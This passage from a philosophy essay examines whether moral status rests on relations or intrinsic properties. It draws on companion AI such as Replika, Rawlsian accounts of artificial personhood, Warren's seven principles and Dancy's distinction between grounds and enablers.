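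The same problem affects conversational AI, which can invite attachment without a face or fur. Pasandi and Pasandi describe how the company behind the companion app Replika changed its companions' personalities in 2023 without consulting users. Researchers at Harvard Business School later found evidence that the change had measurably harmed users' mental health.

Pasandi and Pasandi argue that the main governance frameworks for AI miss harms of this kind because they treat every use of an AI system as the use of a tool. Their alternative, RELATE, has four principles: relational primacy, capability assessment, graduated standing and ecological accountability. It sorts interactions between people and AI systems into four tiers and would introduce "relational impact assessments" of products such as companion apps. They do not claim that any current system is conscious. They think nobody can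 verify consciousness in a machine, and that if regulators wait for proof, these relationships will go unregulated.

The Replika case is a strong argument for regulating companion apps, but everyone demonstrably harmed was human. As with the hikers and Mountain X, the reason to regulate comes from the people who are attached. A regulator could require the company to warn its users, or to let them keep the old personality, without supposing that the companion had lost anything. Pasandi and Pasandi present RELATE as an account of *moral patiency*, the ability to receive moral consideration, and the users' grief does not show that the software has it.

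### Two strategies for different jobs

A compromise proposed in 2024 is meant to end the dispute by weakening both positions. Under *constrained individualism*, a robot's properties can give people reasons, but only in light of roles and commitments those people already have. Under *constrained relationalism*, properties are sometimes the right thing to cite, but people also need to examine how they came to draw the boundaries of their moral community.

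The two views then become strategies for different tasks. Individualism helps when people with different outlooks have to agree on rules. Members of a research ethics committee may disagree about religion and politics, but nearly all of them will accept that an animal's capacity to suffer matters, so they can write a policy around it. The relational approach helps people question what they take for granted. The proposal gives the example of surgeons who work beside intelligent machines and begin to wonder whether these are fellow surgeons. A list of properties may be of little use to them, and a film such as *Ex Machina* might help more.

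This is sensible advice about how to deliberate, but it gives up a great deal as an account of moral status, because on this view no property provides an agent-neutral reason. One example in the proposal is a religious fundamentalist who thinks that only beings with souls matter. If none of his commitments gives him a reason to care about pain, it seems that a dog's pain gives him no reason to stop kicking it. Individualists hold their view largely because they think he has such a reason whether or not he cares about pain.

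The method for making rules also has a gap. It requires policymakers to identify the stakeholders and then look for properties that matter to them. But they can't identify the stakeholders without first deciding whether the laboratory animals or the robots count morally.

The compromise highlights a fact that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh tend to neglect. People very often justify their treatment of others by citing properties, as when a mother tells her son not to pull the cat's tail because it hurts. A theory on which such explanations always come after the real decision has to explain why they also change people's minds. If the cat turned out to be a toy, the mother would probably let him carry on.

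### Persons without feelings

Coeckelbergh moved to relations partly because robots failed the usual criteria, most prominently sentience. But a theory can drop sentience and still ground moral status in capacities. In 2025, Leibo and colleagues proposed a pragmatic account of personhood that can apply to AI systems and does not appeal to consciousness. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) develops an approach of this kind in detail, using John Rawls's political philosophy.

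Rawls held that free and equal citizens are people with two *moral powers*. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand and act from fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes a life worth living. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience. A system with no inner experience could therefore in principle be a person, and "a self-authenticating source of valid claims".

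They do not think that any current AI system has these two powers, and they expect that engineers would have to build them in deliberately. Their candidates are language models inside software that lets the models plan, remember and use tools. To qualify, such a system would need commitments that persist over time, and they doubt that something could be a person for only a few minutes.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see four possible responses. Philosophers could add sentience to Rawls's conception, abandon that conception, give artificial persons the same rights as human ones, or accept them as persons and rethink what different kinds of persons owe one another. They tentatively favour the last. Adding sentience would make equal citizenship depend on a disputed philosophical doctrine, which Rawls wanted to avoid. Giving everyone identical rights would ignore large differences between kinds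 of persons, such as what each needs to continue existing. Persons who can be copied, for instance, would raise new questions about voting.

The obvious objection is that a being to which nothing feels good or bad has nothing at stake. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that suffering is not all that matters about persons, and that treating a person as *merely* sentient would seriously wrong her. This is true of human beings, but they are also sentient, so the human case does not show that the higher capacities would be enough without feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can point to the system's own conception of the good, which others could frustrate. Delon's view that a being might have a welfare because it has its own aims would support them. Someone who thinks frustration matters only if it is felt will not accept this. Both sides look for the ground of moral considerability in the system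 itself, but they disagree about which capacities count.

Relations do play a part in Rawls's theory. The sense of justice is a capacity for cooperating with others, and Rawls draws his conception of the person from ideas in the public culture of democratic societies. One could therefore say that a shared political culture makes the two moral powers count, while each person's status rests on having them. A system with both powers would qualify whether or not people liked it, and being loved by many people would not make Paro qualify.

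## Whether a relational ground rules out an intrinsic one

A resident of a nursing home might believe that her Paro counts because she loves it, and that her nurse counts because he can suffer. She may be wrong about Paro, but the two beliefs are consistent. Whether a relational ground leaves room for an intrinsic one depends on which of three claims someone makes about relations:

- The *modest claim* is that relations ground some moral status.
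- The *sweeping claim* is that relations ground all moral status.
- The *ascription claim* is that no property gives a being moral status until people ascribe that status to it.

The modest claim contradicts moral individualism, which allows *only* intrinsic grounds, but it doesn't rule any of them out. If being someone's child gives a baby moral status, the capacity for pain can still give some moral status to both the baby and a dog.

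The claim that moral considerability always depends on a relation conflicts with intrinsic grounds, because it implies that no being counts just because of what it is like in itself. In a weaker form of the claim, every ground includes a relation but can also include intrinsic properties, so a man's capacity to suffer would contribute to his moral status but would never be enough for it.

According to the ascription claim, a fox's pain gives nobody a reason to free it from a snare until people ascribe moral status to foxes. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can be read as making a weaker claim, that human practice explains why suffering counts. A practice of caring about suffering can cover a fox that nobody has ever thought about, so the fox's capacity to suffer can still ground its status.

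| View | What the relation does | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Harman's Ever Conscious View | Nothing, though other people's actions affect whether a fetus will ever be conscious | None of the three |
| Palmer | Past conduct creates special duties to help | None of the three |
| Tannenbaum and Jaworska | A mentor helps a baby to exercise a capacity of her own | None, unless the capacity depends on species norms |
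| Attributions Endow-II | Love or worship gives status to things that otherwise lack it | Modest |
| Cohen | Belonging to a species that reasons is enough for full status | Modest |
| Steinbock | Being a moral agent's child strengthens a status the baby already has | Modest |
| Delon | Dependence and vulnerability add to the status of beings with a welfare | Modest |
| Kittay | Being someone's child is enough for full status | Modest, or possibly sweeping |
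| Anderson | A being's rights depend on how it can live with others | Sweeping, in the weaker form |
| Metz | Status depends on the capacity to relate to human beings | Sweeping if that capacity is relational, otherwise none |
| Noddings, as Metz reads her | A being counts only if it does or would respond to someone's care | Sweeping |
| Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) | Communities decide and confer status | Ascription |

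Most of the relational views make only the modest claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts based on special relationships as *disjunctive* because they add a relation as an alternative to sophisticated mental capacities. Kittay is harder to place. If being someone's child is merely sufficient for full status, other things could be sufficient too, but Delon reads her account as fully relational. Anderson, whom Delon quotes, writes that moral considerability "depends, deeply, on the kind of relations" a being can have with us. She denies that it rests only on intrinsic properties, but they could still contribute to it on her view.

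### Warren's seven principles

Mary Anne Warren (1997) gives the most detailed version of the modest claim. She argues that no single property can be the only criterion of moral status, and proposes seven principles instead. Wetlesen (1999), in *The Moral Status of Beings who are not Persons*, divides them into three that rest on a being's internal properties and four that rest on its relations. The three intrinsic principles are listed first below.

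1. *Respect for Life*: people must not kill or harm living organisms without good reason.
2. *Anti-Cruelty*: people must not kill sentient beings or make them suffer, unless there is no other feasible way to achieve something important to human beings or others with a stronger status.
3. *Agent's Rights*: moral agents have full and equal basic rights, including rights to life and liberty.
4. *Human Rights*: human beings who are capable of sentience but not of moral agency have the same rights, within the limits of their capacities.
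5. *Ecological*: living things that are important to their ecosystems have a stronger status than their intrinsic properties alone would give them, and people may accord a stronger status to species and habitats too.
6. *Interspecific*: animals that belong to a community with human beings also have a stronger status than their intrinsic properties alone would give them.
7. *Transitivity of Respect*: moral agents should respect one another's attributions of moral status, as far as this is feasible and morally permissible.

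The principles limit one another. Only the Agent's Rights principle has no qualifying clause, so nobody may set aside a person's rights on the grounds that an animal is a beloved member of the household. As Warren words them, the Ecological and Interspecific Principles only strengthen a being's status. A blog post, *Warren's Multi-criterial theory of moral status*, suggests that the Ecological Principle can also lower the status of vermin, but nothing in Warren's wording of the principle states this.

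The post applies the Interspecific Principle to its author's parrot, Pierre, who has a stronger status than the wild birds in the back yard. But a parrot may also have a different kind of mind from those birds, so two dogs from one litter make a cleaner comparison. One lives with a family, and the other has lived on the streets since somebody abandoned it as a puppy.

The pet and the stray are both alive and sentient, so Warren's principles of Respect for Life and Anti-Cruelty protect them equally, and a man who kicks either of them for fun acts wrongly. Neither is a moral agent or a human being, and neither is likely to be important to an ecosystem. But the pet belongs to a community with human beings, which gives it a stronger status, and other people should respect the status its family attributes to it. If a firefighter who knows neither dog can carry only one out of a burning building,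 Warren's theory seems to favour the pet. The answer is less clear if the local shopkeepers feed the stray and have named it, because it may then belong to the community too.

### Grounds and enablers

The pet's place in the family might affect its moral status without being a ground of it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy distinguishes the facts that are reasons for an action from the facts that allow them to be reasons. Suppose a woman promises to lend a man her van. Her promise is a reason to lend it to him, unless he got the promise by threatening her. The absence of threats is therefore necessary for the promise to count, but it is not itself a reason to lend him the van. She does not owe other people the use of her van just because they have never threatened her.

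*Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a course handout on Dancy's work, calls a fact of this kind an *enabler*. An *intensifier* strengthens a reason that another fact provides. For example, if a stranger collapses in the street, her need is the reason to help her, and that reason may be stronger if no one else can help.

Dancy applies the same distinction to value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen report that he allows a thing's value to result entirely from its intrinsic features and yet to change when other objects change, because those objects affect whether the intrinsic features can produce the value. A discussion of Dancy in the TLS gives the example of someone who thinks pain is bad but pain for murderers is good. This person thinks Mary's pain becomes good if she has murdered Jim. The pain is still what is good, and the murder enables it to be good.

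A relation could be necessary for moral status without being its ground. Metz thinks people owe nothing to beings they could never affect. One could restate this as the view that an alien's capacity for friendship grounds its status, but only if human beings can affect it. On Steinbock's view, being a moral agent's child might strengthen the status that consciousness gives a baby. Warren's Interspecific Principle could work similarly. Any dog's sentience would be the reason not to hurt it, and a pet dog's place in a human community would strengthen that reason.

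It follows that exact duplicates can differ in moral status even if every ground of moral status is intrinsic. A moral individualist can accept this without contradicting her view as stated, but the view would lose much of its appeal, because a being would no longer keep its status wherever it went. The distinction would not help the man in the forest either. If recognition by other people merely enables his capacities to give him moral status, he still has none while nobody recognises him.

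Some philosophers doubt that enablers differ from grounds. The handout describes the reply that the full reason to lend the van is that the woman *freely* promised, which includes the absence of threats. Similarly, the full ground of the pet's stronger status would be that it is a sentient member of a human community, which is partly relational. Dancy objects that if the ground has to include every enabler, and whatever enables the enablers, it will grow to include nearly every fact about the case. The handout casts doubt on this, since it is hard to find more than three or four such facts in any of his examples. *Particularism and Supervenience* gives a pragmatic account of the distinction, based on two uses of the word "make". If such an account is right, whether someone calls a relation an enabler or part of the ground may depend largely on what she is trying to explain. In the case of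 the man in the forest, the important question is whether the relation is necessary at all.

### Whether loved beings outrank unloved ones

Killing a friendless widower would be just as wrong as killing a man of similar age and ability who has a large and devoted family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan lists social circumstances, along with age, intelligence and temperament, among the things people think make no difference to how wrong it is to kill someone with full moral status. A mixed theory on which belonging to a family raises a dog's status therefore has to explain why it does not raise a man's.

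Warren answers, as Lovering explains, that moral status increases with a being's morally relevant properties until it reaches a threshold, after which further properties make no difference. Both men reach the threshold because they are moral agents, so the family adds nothing to moral status. Similarly, someone born in a country to parents who are its citizens may qualify for citizenship on both grounds, but she still gets only one vote.

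The comparison shows that a ceiling makes sense, but not why there should be one. Legislators can decide that a second qualification will not count, but moral theorists have to explain why something that matters below the ceiling stops mattering once it is reached. Individualists face a similar problem. The philosopher Richard Arneson asks why, if the capacity to choose one's own ends gives people full moral status, someone who can pursue many ends should not count for more than someone who can make only a few simple choices. So anyone who believes that all persons are equal has to explain why exceeding the minimum makes no difference, whether or not relations are among the grounds.

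The ceiling does not help the stray, which remains below it. Defenders of the Interspecific Principle can accept that pets have a stronger status than strays, but then whoever abandoned the puppy also deprived it of the stronger status it would have had in a family. Delon argues that a status with both intrinsic and relational sources is still impartial, because similar animals can have different interests and expectations in different surroundings. A pet that has learned to expect company may suffer more than a stray if it spends a week alone. That extra suffering would be a good reason to visit the pet, but an individualist can give the same reason.

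The Human Rights Principle gives unloved babies the same moral status as loved babies. But Wetlesen describes its basis as membership of a human society, and it is unclear in what sense a newborn belongs to a society if nobody has taken her in. If she belongs merely because she is human, the principle comes close to grounding moral status in species membership, with the difficulties of that view.

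### Counting one relationship twice

A dog's owner has a special obligation to feed it. If their relationship also raises the dog's moral status, a mixed theory, which grounds status in both intrinsic properties and relationships, may count the relationship twice. Wetlesen makes this objection about organisms that belong to endangered species. He agrees with Warren that the danger to the species can strengthen people's duties toward the organism, but he thinks it redundant to add that the organism has a higher status. In his view, an organism's status depends only on its inherent properties. He lists the obligations that people took on by domesticating a species as a separate consideration.

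He thinks two of Warren's other relational principles are also redundant. Transitivity of Respect adds nothing to the duty to respect persons, and the Human Rights Principle is unnecessary if human beings who cannot act as moral agents still have the *capability* of moral agency. If he is right about all four, Warren's theory needs only its three intrinsic principles. But it is hard to believe that a person with a profound and permanent disability has a capability for moral agency that she could never exercise, and this assumption needs defending at least as much as the Human Rights Principle does.

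A defender of mixed theories can reply with Delon's point that one relationship may give different people different reasons. The owner's special obligation binds only the owner, while the pet's status is supposed to give everyone a reason. *Uni-criterial vs. Multi-criterial Theories of Moral Status* quotes Warren as saying that ascriptions of moral status are very general claims about how to treat "entities of a particular sort". Such claims can be about pets in general, but not about one family's dog in particular.

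This is a fair reply, but it needs a case in which a stranger has an additional reason to help the pet for the pet's own sake. *Warren's Multi-criterial theory of moral status* describes its author's aunt, who spent $20,000 on chemotherapy for her cat, which died anyway. He would not have spent the money himself, but he understands why she did, because the cat was her constant companion and she regarded it as family. It does not seem to follow that a stranger with money to give had a stronger reason, for the cat's own sake, to help this cat than to help a stray with the same cancer. The aunt's attachment explains her conduct and gives her friends a reason to be kind to her. At least for pets, Wetlesen's simpler account seems sufficient.

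### Unconnected routes to one status

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a possible drawback of some disjunctive views is that they give no unified account of full moral status. If either having a sophisticated mind or being human is enough for that status, one qualification is purely psychological and the other purely biological. It may seem a strange coincidence that such different facts entitle beings to exactly the same treatment.

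This objection threatens Warren's theory less than it seems to, because most of her principles offer different kinds or degrees of protection. Being alive protects a thistle only from pointless destruction, and being sentient protects a mouse from cruelty, but neither gives anything a right to liberty. The difficulty arises with Agent's Rights and Human Rights, because these two principles give the same rights on different grounds. An adult has them because she is a moral agent, and a baby has them because she belongs with human beings, so Warren has to explain why belonging justifies the same rights as agency.

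Different facts can have the same result without it being a coincidence. Arsenic and cobra venom, for instance, are both deadly, though they act on the body in unrelated ways. But a toxicologist can explain how each one kills. According to the encyclopedia, hardly any defenders of a proposed ground explain why it should confer moral status, except some who appeal to capacities such as autonomy or sentience. So a second ground of full moral status is no problem in itself, but it needs its own explanation.

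Treating relations as intensifiers would restore some unity. On that reading of Steinbock, consciousness grounds the moral status of both babies and dogs, and being a moral agent's child only strengthens the baby's status. It would still be unclear why the relation strengthens the baby's status by just enough to make it full.

### Whose sake an attributed status serves

Even if a being's moral status comes wholly from other people's attributions, the reasons to treat it well need not be for the sake of those people. A claim that one person creates can belong to another. If a woman leaves her house to her granddaughter Clara, Clara's claim to it depends entirely on her grandmother's decision, but a tenant who refuses to leave still wrongs Clara.

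In the same way, a preference could confer value on Princess Diana's dress without making the dress valuable for the sake of whoever has the preference. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen report that Korsgaard later gave up the views that conferred value passes from people to the things they choose and that whatever confers value must itself be valuable.

But Clara was already someone whose life could go well or badly, and the bequest gave her something to lose. A statue has no such life. In 2001 the Taliban dynamited two colossal sixth-century Buddhas carved into sandstone cliffs at Bamiyan in Afghanistan. They considered the statues idols, while many other people considered them sacred or part of the world's heritage. *Warren's Multi-criterial theory of moral status* holds that attributions can give such objects moral standing. It suggests that the Taliban might have covered the statues instead,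 to respect both groups' values. This would have been a sensible compromise between people, and they could have reached it without asking whether being covered is good for a statue.

People also have reasons to treat a being *as if* it had full moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone might favour treating all human beings this way because a more complicated rule would be easy to misapply, and vulnerable people who do have full status, such as drug convicts, might suffer as a result. The simpler rule would also protect us if we ever became cognitively impaired. Like Kant's reason for not being cruel to animals, these reasons are for the sake of someone other than the being itself, here the convicts or our future selves.

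So ascribing moral status to a being seems able to create reasons to act for its sake only if it has a welfare, or at least some aims. But a being that can suffer does not seem to need the ascription, because its suffering already gives people a reason to spare it. Defenders of the ascription claim have to deny this. They can say that a fox's pain matters only because people have come to treat foxes as mattering, and that anyone who now frees a fox from a snare does so for the fox's sake. This is consistent, but it implies that in a society that has never ascribed moral status to foxes, nobody has any reason, for the fox's sake, to open the snare. If they reply that the snare is wrong everywhere by the standards of our own practice, they have given up the ascription claim for the weaker reading, on which the fox's pain grounds its status.
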